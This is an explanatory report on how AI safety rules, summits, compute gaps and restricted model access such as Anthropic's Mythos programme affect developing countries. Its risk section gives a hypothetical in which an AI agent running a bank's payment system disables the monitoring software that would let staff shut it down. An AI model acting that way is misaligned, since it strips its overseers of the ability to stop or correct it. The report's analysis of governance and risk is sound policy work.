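# Fitting AI safety and governance to emerging scientific powers and developing countries

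## The countries, the risks and the rules in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety frameworks are the policies, laws and agreements that companies and governments use to try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Most come from a few rich countries and China, because the companies that build the most capable systems are based there, but they also affect people elsewhere. A developer in California that decides who may use a new model is also deciding for people in Lagos and Dhaka, and a law passed in Brussels can determine what a software firm in Nairobi must document before it sells to Europe. These frameworks can protect developing countries, meaning those with low or middle incomes, from dangers that their own regulators may be too small to catch. They can also keep those countries from using AI or doing research on it, and sometimes the same rule has both effects.

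### Four kinds of framework

The company that develops a model usually makes the first decision about it. Its release policy sets out which tests it runs on a model, what results would prevent release, and who may have the model afterwards. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface, or API. It can then log requests, refuse some of them, and cut off a user or a whole country. Or it can publish the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a university institute's yearly survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, more than in any other form. The choice between an API and open weights matters most for frontier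 models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

National laws bind whoever develops, sells or uses AI on a country's territory, and sometimes people outside it. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four classes (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk) and sets duties for each class. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe how EU rules spread to countries that had no vote on them, which scholars call the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji also cite critics who doubt that such rules suit countries with different societies, economies and means of enforcement.

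Governments also control who may buy AI technology. Export rules mainly cover advanced chips, and access rules can cover the models themselves. US limits on chip sales to China are the best-known case, and they show how a rule aimed at one country can affect another. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, includes a September 2026 analysis of trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch finds the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling of chips through Malaysia, a middle-income country that did not write the US rules but is now central to the problem of enforcing them.

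International agreements on AI range from non-binding declarations to a legally binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued the first binding agreement in 2024, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists nine countries that signed in September 2024, plus the EU, which signed on behalf of its members. Of the nine, only Georgia and Moldova are developing countries.

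These frameworks differ in who can change them. A Nigerian legislator can amend a Nigerian bill and press the government to argue over a treaty's wording, but has no vote on a Californian company's release policy or a US export rule.

### What countries can do with AI

A country's income is a poor guide to how a given rule will affect it, because limits on chips affect countries that train their own models, while limits on access affect those that only rent them.

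India trains large models, though they are some way from the frontier. In February 2026 the laboratory Sarvam AI launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and BharatGen, a government-backed project, launched a 17-billion-parameter model that handles 22 Indian languages. The largest parameter counts that developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI, and the leading American companies have stopped reporting theirs.

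Brazil is an example of a country that adapts existing models. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI made its first Sabiá models in 2023 by further training existing models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but it requires that someone else has published the weights. India and Brazil are emerging scientific powers, meaning developing countries with enough researchers, computing power and money to train models or substantially adapt them.

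Zambia mainly uses AI that others build. By Okolo and Raji's count of July 2025, it was one of 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy, though a strategy is much easier to produce than a data centre. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that countries like Zambia can benefit from AI without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", but that they must adapt the tools they import to local languages, data and institutions. On that view, moving from using AI to adapting it matters more for a country than racing to the frontier. The grouping of countries is rough, since one start-up in a capital city may be adapting models while most of the country is offline.

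China calls itself a developing country and would top any list of emerging scientific powers, but its situation is closer to that of the United States. Stanford HAI credits it with 30 notable models in 2025 and with more AI publications and citations than any other country. Where this debate concerns developing countries, China appears mostly as a supplier of open-weight models, aid and training, and as the promoter of an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

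### The divide in figures

The gap is widest in compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. *How to bridge the global AI divide*, an undated article from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts Africa and Latin America together at 3%. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

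Data centres of all kinds are somewhat less concentrated. In November 2025 the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) put the share of world capacity in low- and middle-income countries, presumably including China, at 23%. The 24 poorest economies together have less than 0.1%, according to World Bank figures in Axios' June article *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

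Even the emerging scientific powers appear to have little of the world's computing power. India's public pool, which the government shares out through a compute portal, had 38,000 graphics processors in February 2026, with more than 20,000 to come. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. If each Indian processor counts as one H100, the pool is about 0.2% of that total. This understates India's compute because private companies there have their own chips, but the public pool is the part that the state can direct to researchers and start-ups.

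Research output is usually measured by counting notable models. In 2025 the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, and Stanford HAI's chart shows one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. No developing country other than China appears. The count should be read with some caution because Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates, and the chart covers only selected places. The data also date from 12 February 2026, a few days before Sarvam's launch. According to the same Stanford HAI survey, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. This may matter more to India or Brazil in the long run than the model count, but the survey's headline figures do not show how many of these people stayed in developing countries.

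The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chinese AI firms also receive state-backed support, and UNCTAD cites an estimate of $210 billion over a decade. Few developing countries could make up for a lack of private investors with state support.

Use of AI is spreading faster than the means to build it. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given quarter from its own anonymised usage data, with adjustments. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 27.5% in the "Global North" and 15.4% in the "Global South". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported second-quarter figures of 28.8% and 16.2% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Both reports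 describe a widening gap, and it did widen, from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. Proportionally, however, use grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2% against 4.7%. One quarter is too short to establish a trend either way. It is clearer that internet access limits how far use can spread. According to World Bank figures from November 2025, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 27% in low-income ones.

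Many of the same countries are absent when governments discuss the rules. UNCTAD reported in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the "Global South", were party to none of seven international initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the Council of Europe convention. The count comes from a UN advisory body's work in 2024, so it predates the two most recent summits. Some developing countries do take part, including India and Brazil, which belong to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration. Most of the absent countries are mainly users of AI, and their governments have to make their case elsewhere, chiefly at the UN.

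### Misuse, accident, loss of control and missed use

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI tool to cause harm, for example by cloning a Nigerian candidate's voice and circulating a fake concession on the eve of the vote. The African Union listed this kind of AI-driven misinformation among the risks in its continental strategy of July 2024.

Accidents are harms that nobody intends. Okolo and Raji point out that developing countries often rely on systems that perform poorly there because their training data reflect Western conditions. A crop-disease app trained on American fields might misread a Kenyan farmer's maize and recommend the wrong spray. Tests in California might not reveal the fault, because it appears only in Kenyan conditions.

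Loss of control means a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an Indian bank might give an AI agent the job of keeping its payment system running, and the agent might disable the monitoring software that would have let staff shut it down. If the bank rents the model from a foreign company, the model would be even harder to correct, because the engineers who could retrain it work for that company under another country's law.

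Missed use is the harm that follows when people go without a technology that would have helped them. A rural clinic in Zambia that could use an AI tool to read patients' health data, but has none, suffers this harm every day, though nothing visibly goes wrong. The potential scale is large if the World Bank is right. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the August announcement of its development report, says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It also estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones.

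That condition affects how much blame safety rules deserve. The clinic may lack the tool because a developer withheld it from Zambia, or because the clinic has no reliable electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a survey of regional data, lists the constraints on adoption as weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. Loosening a release policy would not fix any of these. Safety rules probably constrain the emerging scientific powers more, because they have the electricity and engineers but not enough chips and model weights.

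The African Union's strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, sorts risks differently, under four headings: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and the water that data centres consume; system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of privacy; structural risks, such as unemployment and the gap in access to AI; and risks to African values. By including the gap in access, the strategy treats missed use as a danger in its own right, but it has no separate heading for loss of control.

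### From Bletchley to Geneva

The same difference in priorities runs through the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, the summit's main concern was existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Twenty-eight countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for closer cooperation on risk-based policies.

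At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments put innovation on the agenda alongside security and proposed an international network of AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test models and study their risks. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the event had been renamed the AI Action Summit and discussion had shifted to economic and social effects.

India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent delegations. Safety was now one topic among several, with one of the seven working groups on safe and trusted AI and others on economic growth, inclusion, skills and wider access to AI resources. Digital Watch observes that each summit reflected the character of its host, and a country with India's needs was likely to treat missing out on AI's benefits as a leading concern. It is less clear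 whether the broader agenda gave poorer countries more say over the rules. Critics saw the summit as a trade fair, with over 300 exhibitors and a roundtable that gave company heads equal standing with governments, while civil society had no comparable platform.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office (BAKOM) names two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is thus a main priority again, now alongside prosperity and progress. The UN also now runs its own Dialogue on AI governance alongside the summits. The Swiss office calls its two priorities complementary, but they are harder to reconcile in practice, for example when a health ministry has to decide whether its clinics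 get a model this year or after another round of tests.

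## Arguments for and against treating countries differently

A year of extra tests on a diagnostic tool may burden a German hospital very little but a Zambian clinic a great deal. This is the simplest reason for a differentiated approach, in which a rule or agreement varies duties, deadlines or help according to a country's or developer's circumstances. Opponents answer that a dangerous model is dangerous wherever someone runs it. Both points can be right, but the two sides tend to argue as if the only choice were between strict and lax rules.

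### Four things that can vary

A rule might require that an AI tool for reading chest X-rays be tested before clinics use it. Governments can treat countries differently under such a rule in four ways. They can vary the level of protection, such as how many tuberculosis cases the tool may miss. They can vary who is responsible for the testing, which could be the company that built the tool, the importer, the clinic or the health ministry. They can give some countries a later deadline. They can also help some countries, perhaps by paying for a collection of local X-rays to test the tool on.

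A reason to vary one requirement between countries may not justify varying another. Suppose a health ministry assessing a diagnostic tool employs two people who understand machine learning. That is a good reason to give the ministry more time, pay for more staff, or make the developer do the testing, but not to let the tool miss more cases, because the patients are just as ill. Similarly, the benefits patients lose while a tool is unavailable can justify letting clinics start using it before every test is complete, but they don't affect who should pay for the tests.

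Help is the easiest of the four to defend, because applying one standard to every country also requires it. A country that cannot test AI X-ray tools cannot enforce the same standard as Germany, even if it adopts the same rules.

### The case for difference

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm that an AI system does depends on where people use it.
2. Going without the system costs more where doctors, teachers and other services are scarce.
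3. Regulators in developing countries have fewer staff to license, inspect and monitor AI.
4. The companies that build frontier models create most of the risk peculiar to those models, and almost none of them are in developing countries.
5. Therefore rules should vary with a country's circumstances.

There is good evidence that local conditions matter. Anthony, Sharma and Noor's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Tanzania's government tried to use AI to decide which roads to repair first. More than 95% of the country's roads are partly paved dirt, and the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads. The government and a group of scientists had to label a new set of road images by hand and train an algorithm from scratch. This supports using different tests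 in different places, but hardly supports using weaker ones, since an importer who relied on the American results would have needed an additional check in Tanzania.

Local conditions also affect which mistakes matter most. Anthony and colleagues point out that the developers of a tuberculosis tool must choose between more false alarms and more missed cases. A city hospital can identify a false alarm with a second test the same afternoon, while a village clinic may have to send the patient on a day's journey. But if the clinic misses a case and sends the patient home, the patient may never come back. A health ministry could reasonably set the threshold differently from the developer.

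A shortage of doctors strengthens the case for using an imperfect diagnostic tool. Rural India has on average less than one doctor for every 1,000 patients, according to World Health Organization figures that Anthony and colleagues cite. If a tool detected 80 of every 100 tuberculosis cases, a hospital whose doctors already detect 90 would miss ten more by relying on it, while a clinic that detects only 30 would find 50 more.

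*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) builds on this contrast. LaForge, an analyst at the American think tank New America, argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse while developing countries worry more about missed use, and he wants both concerns to get equal weight. The comparison works best for a tool like the X-ray reader, where the people who risk a wrong diagnosis might also gain a right one. It does not work for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because most of the potential victims would not benefit from the clinic's better service, and many would live in other countries.

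On regulators' capacity, LaForge warns that licensing regimes and monitoring bodies that might suit Brussels or Beijing could stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília, slow the adoption of AI tools and even endanger human rights. He gives no example of licensing ruining a firm, so the economic part of the warning is a prediction. The human rights part is more credible because a body that can demand records of how people use AI is dangerous where courts cannot restrain it. There is also some evidence that developing countries borrow rules more than they write them. A review by New America and the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, covered nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa.

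The point about frontier developers is strong, but it concerns companies more than countries. A duty that applied only to frontier developers would exempt nearly all firms in developing countries without naming any country. If Sarvam AI in India built a model as capable as the best American ones, it would have the same duties by the same reasoning.

So the premises support quite a lot of variation between countries in who does the work, who pays for it, and when it happens. They give much less support to a lower level of protection, and only for tools whose risks fall on their users.

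### The case for one standard

The main objection to treating countries differently is that the worst harms cross borders. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control was a danger no state could contain alone. If a model can help criminals break into banks, a bank in Lagos is exposed whether the model came from California or Nairobi. Some governments reached the same conclusion that week. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, urged countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models, and that the prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, said national laws alone could not regulate a technology that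 crosses every border.

Supporters of treating countries differently can accept all of this for frontier models and still want rules for other AI systems to vary by country. A crop-disease app that gives Kenyan farmers bad advice does not endanger people in Norway. Wadephul himself asked for common requirements only for the most capable models. But the set of dangerous models may grow. An Indian or Brazilian laboratory may later be able to build a capability that only a handful of companies can build this year, especially if it starts from another developer's published weights. An exemption by country would then cover developers of dangerous models, while a rule based on what a model can do would still apply to them.

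Exemptions might also attract reckless developers. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with undemanding rules, and an AI company could do something similar. Argentina is already seeking business on these terms. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Javier Milei promising the General Assembly that Argentina would not regulate preemptively, and offering tax incentives as well as limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. His offer does not show that any developer has moved to escape safety rules.

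Moving a frontier laboratory would be hard because it needs enormous data centres, and with most of the world's AI compute in the United States, few other places could host one. Governments of large markets could also refuse to admit models from developers that had skipped the tests. But a company that rents a model and runs agents on it needs little more than an office and a bank account, so Milei's offer of limited liability may be more attractive than a light rule on training. Rich countries can be havens too, so it is odd to worry mainly about poor ones. President Donald Trump told the same General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), so most frontier developers could avoid an international standard without moving.

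Different rules can cost money even when nobody abuses them. If preparing a product's documents costs $50,000 for each new market, a Kenyan start-up with annual revenue of $1 million would spend $150,000, or 15% of a year's revenue, to sell in three markets. The same expense would be negligible for a multinational. Divergent rules could therefore hurt the small firms that differentiation is meant to help, while a common standard would let them prepare their documents once. This is a serious argument against different forms, definitions and test methods, but a weaker one against different deadlines or pass marks, because countries that accept the same test report can still require different scores. A single standard can also be more expensive for small firms if it is designed for companies with legal departments.

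### Why highly capable AI matters to countries that do not build it

The remaining objection is that weaker rules would leave poorer people with less protection, when they may need more. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make this objection most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and in 2024 they expected the leading models to reach that point within five to ten years. They identify six ways such systems could harm developing countries.

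The first is economic. Many developing countries earn export income from cheap labour, for example by providing telemarketing and computer services to companies in rich countries. If AI can do that work for less, the companies can bring it home and automate it, and if robots improve, factories may follow. The exporting country then loses income that it was counting on to industrialise. Abungu and colleagues describe a loss of trade as well as jobs, and a small share of jobs may bring in a large share of a country's foreign earnings. Their argument may therefore still hold even though the World Bank found that generative AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in developing countries than in rich ones.

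They also expect more damaging wars. By the count they cite, Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020. Armed groups there could get AI weapons without developing them. Foreign backers could supply the weapons, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly supplied drones and weapons in Sudan. Smugglers could also bring them in, or fighters could adapt commercial products as prices fall.

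Repression is another concern, because AI makes it cheap for a government to watch its whole population, and many developing countries have weak institutions for preventing this. Some have no data protection law, others don't enforce theirs, and Abungu and colleagues describe courts that are often corrupt or under political influence. Their related worry about manipulation is more speculative. It rests on surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil and India express more trust in AI than people in rich countries do, and on research linking less education with belief in misinformation. Neither measures whether AI manipulates people in developing countries more easily. Abungu and colleagues also warn that AI could entrench Western culture at the expense of others.

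The sixth harm is loss of control. Developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act in line with human values, and Abungu and colleagues warn of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Unlike the other five harms, this one depends little on local institutions. A Zambian law on AI would do little about it, so they want everyone who cares about these countries to try to influence how companies develop the models.

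The paper is therefore a strong argument against a lower level of protection, but not against differentiation as a whole. Weak courts and small regulators are reasons to place more of the duty on developers, who are better able to carry it, and to send more help. They are also a reason to doubt release decisions based on conditions in rich countries. A developer might judge a model safe to publish because American hospitals can recover quickly from a cyberattack, even though a hospital in Malawi might lose access to its records for months.

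Advocates of treating countries differently have one good reply: delay also leaves people unprotected. A strict rule that keeps an AI X-ray tool out of a clinic does not help a patient there with undiagnosed tuberculosis. This justifies a faster decision about the tool, but not exempting a government's purchase of surveillance software from scrutiny because the country is poor.

### Does safety help innovation?

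Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in a Brookings essay, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, that safety and innovation largely do not conflict, because lasting innovation depends on safety. They say that attention to local risks makes a technology more likely to work, security makes people trust it enough to use it, and clear rules attract foreign investors. If they are right, lighter safety duties would hold back the developing countries that ask for them.

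The mechanisms are plausible, but the examples do not establish them. Wiaterek and colleagues credit the success of M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, to institutional backing and robust security. They do not compare it with a similar but less secure service, so they cannot show that security caused the success. Kenyans may have adopted it mainly because they needed a cheap way to send money home. Kenya's central bank also let the service start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments, so supporters of light regulation can cite M-PESA as evidence too.

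The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues treat it as a case of ignoring local risks, such as a shortage of engineers and environmental hazards. But the Philippine government shelved the plant in 1986, the year that President Ferdinand Marcos fell from power and the Chernobyl reactor exploded, so it is hard to separate the role of the plant's own defects from that of politics and public fear. A sceptic could even call Bataan a case of missed use, since the country never got the electricity it had paid for.

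Costa Rica's case is the most relevant of the three. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4% of annual GDP. The case shows that an attack on a middle-income country's computers can be extremely expensive, but not that any particular safety measure would have prevented it or led Costa Rica to innovate more. None of the three cases concerns an AI system, though Costa Rica's matters more now that AI can help attackers.

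Their figure for Africa can't be relied on. They write that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but the continent's GDP that year was well over $2 trillion, of which $4.12 billion is about 0.2% at most. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and it matters which, because a loss of 10% of GDP would make cybercrime one of the continent's greatest economic problems.

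The evidence on trust is also more mixed than the essay suggests. Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is already high across these countries, and surveys in the paper by Abungu and colleagues found the same in Brazil, India and South Africa. But Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. The two findings may cover different places, since India and Brazil are far from the poorest countries. Better safety can protect people who already trust AI from misplaced trust, but it may not persuade many more of them to use it, so the argument from M-PESA is stronger where people don't yet trust AI.

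The narrower claim that some safety measures pay for themselves still holds. Testing a tool on local X-rays probably does, because nurses will soon stop using a tool that fails. Paperwork that a small firm completes only to satisfy a foreign regulator may not, unless it gives the firm access to a market worth more than the paperwork costs.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

At the UN's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, and Finland and Norway had launched an appeal for testing and common standards. Developing countries' responses did not fit clearly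 on either side of the argument over treating countries differently.

Nigeria sounded the most impatient with talk of AI risk. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. Yet the full text, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), contains no request for an exemption from AI rules. Nigeria wanted climate obligations to reflect historical responsibility and capacity, which is the treaty principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, but on AI it asked for partners to work with its young people. Shettima later said that cyberattacks and other dangers exploit the gaps between countries' responses, a point that opponents of differentiated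 rules could cite.

Argentina and Türkiye disagreed most. Milei offered companies freedom from preemptive regulation, while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common international legal framework was long overdue and called for a UN convention on AI. Such a convention would not have to impose identical duties, since it could give some members more time or more help.

India's position differed from both. Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) quotes its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defending each nation's right to develop models and deployment strategies that suit its own priorities. He also complained that misuse of AI was making bias worse. A right to build models is compatible with a duty to test them, so his speech does not settle what India would accept if one of its laboratories approached the frontier.

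Barbados and South Africa concentrated on who writes the rules. (The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, but at the UN it often speaks for small and vulnerable states.) Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules. Jahangir and Hendrix note that he linked this to the continent's critical minerals and its wish to process more of them at home. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, similarly objected to receiving standards that developing countries had not properly helped to create.

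Having a say in the rules is separate from the four things that can vary. A country could help write a strict standard that applies equally to everyone, or receive a generous exemption it had no part in designing. Most of these governments asked more clearly for a say in the rules than for exemptions, but speeches at the General Assembly are not binding, and the same governments may ask for exemptions once they see a draft text.

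Pakistan came closest to making both arguments at once. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI systems and limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities. He asked for guardrails and warned against fragmented governance. But he also said that efforts to control the pace of frontier AI must not become a new form of gatekeeping. He warned that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back. He wanted these decisions made at the UN, with every country taking part.

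## Restricted access to the most capable models

In April 2026, five months before Dar's speech, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, gave only about 50 organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared criminals would misuse it. Cyber defenders wanted it for the same skill, but most of those in developing countries had to wait.

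### How a restriction works

The developer first tests the model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks an attacker would. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for an already public flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The developer decides which results rule out a normal release. The US government may also see the model early. Hiru News reported that, under a June 2026 executive order, developers are to offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

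Next the developer selects the users it trusts. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software. The developer then sets security conditions to make it harder to steal an account or pass on the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* currently requires a team that wants to use the model for simulated attacks to have phishing-resistant logins, devices that the organisation controls, and background checks on staff. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default to look for misuse.

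Finally, the developer widens access because it has built better safeguards or because secrecy is losing its value. Both reasons applied to Mythos. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

An excluded country cannot appeal at any of these steps. Anthropic takes applications from organisations and individuals, not countries, although a government can apply for its own security team. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the rules provide for no review by anyone outside the company. Anthropic examines every application for the highest level of access together with the US government, so a Kenyan bank seeking it would have to satisfy a foreign company and probably a foreign government too.

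### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

The first users of Mythos were mostly American. In The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), Reuters described them as the Glasswing partners plus about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, and other American banks followed.

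Indian payment companies were pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos within ten days of its launch. One97 Communications (which owns the payment app Paytm), Razorpay and Pine Labs all wanted to use it to search their own systems for flaws, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

Rich countries had to wait as well. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that European banks still had no access in mid-May. National wealth was not enough to get a place in the first round, but it did help countries to complain. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries and central banks from the main economies discuss threats to the financial system. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board on the weaknesses Mythos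 had found. South Africa's central bank governor has a seat there, as TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) noted, but no other African country is a member. Regulators can learn about the risks from a briefing, but it does not give banks a way to scan their own software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but did not name the countries. The names come from the *Financial Times*, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, wrongly credited the news of India's inclusion to Anthropic's own post. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the *Financial Times* list: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. With the United States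 that makes 16, so there may have been few others or none.

On that evidence, India was the only developing country in the programme. The list has no African or Latin American country, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines are missing too. It is not public whether any of the three Indian payment companies was admitted.

Access is much wider now. In October Anthropic opened a verification programme to security teams and individual researchers, who can apply to use Mythos models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version as available to vetted applicants. A researcher in Lagos or São Paulo can therefore apply for a better model than the one Indian companies had to lobby for in April. Anthropic's account of the programme has no breakdown by country, so it is hard to tell how many applicants from developing countries have succeeded.

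### Why selection by scale favours some countries

Anthropic said it chose the June partners based on the damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to choose if places are scarce and the aim is to protect as many people as possible. But only 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants. In every other country, an organisation that serves only that country cannot reach the figure, however important it is there. The populations below are rounded UN estimates for 2025.

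| Country | Population | What 100 million people would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 7% of the population |
| Brazil | 213 million | 47% |
| Nigeria | 237 million | 42% |
| Kenya | 57 million | 1.8 times the population |
| Zambia | 22 million | 4.5 times the population |

To meet this figure, an Indian payment company would need to reach one in fourteen Indians. A Nigerian bank would need to serve about two-fifths of all Nigerians, including children, and a Zambian bank could not meet it even by serving everyone in the country. Anthropic described most, but not all, of its partners this way, so the figure was not a strict requirement, though it still indicates which applicants had the strongest case.

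Population does not explain the whole list, since Belgium has only 12 million people and Nigeria is absent. The *Financial Times* reported that the new partners included Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades. Both have their headquarters in Belgium and serve customers worldwide, which makes the country's inclusion easier to understand. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, is harder to explain, though its membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States may have helped.

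Counting the people affected also leaves out how badly each would suffer. Suppose an attack shut down a mobile-money service that half of Zambians used. It would affect 11 million people, about a tenth of Anthropic's figure, but many of them might have no other way to receive wages or buy food. An attack that inconvenienced 100 million people with several bank cards each could well do less harm. A selection rule could allow for this by reserving some places for organisations that a large share of a country's people depend on.

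### What suppliers' repairs can and cannot protect

Anthropic has a good reply, which is that most Zambians use software that somebody else wrote. If Samsung fixes a flaw in its phones, the fix can reach users in Lusaka as well as Seoul. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many other companies' websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Giving access to one more supplier like this could easily protect more Zambians than giving it to a Zambian bank.

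But suppliers repair only their own products. A national tax authority may run a filing system that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago, and no global company has a reason to scan it. Countries that built their own digital services, often because foreign ones did not suit them, have more such software.

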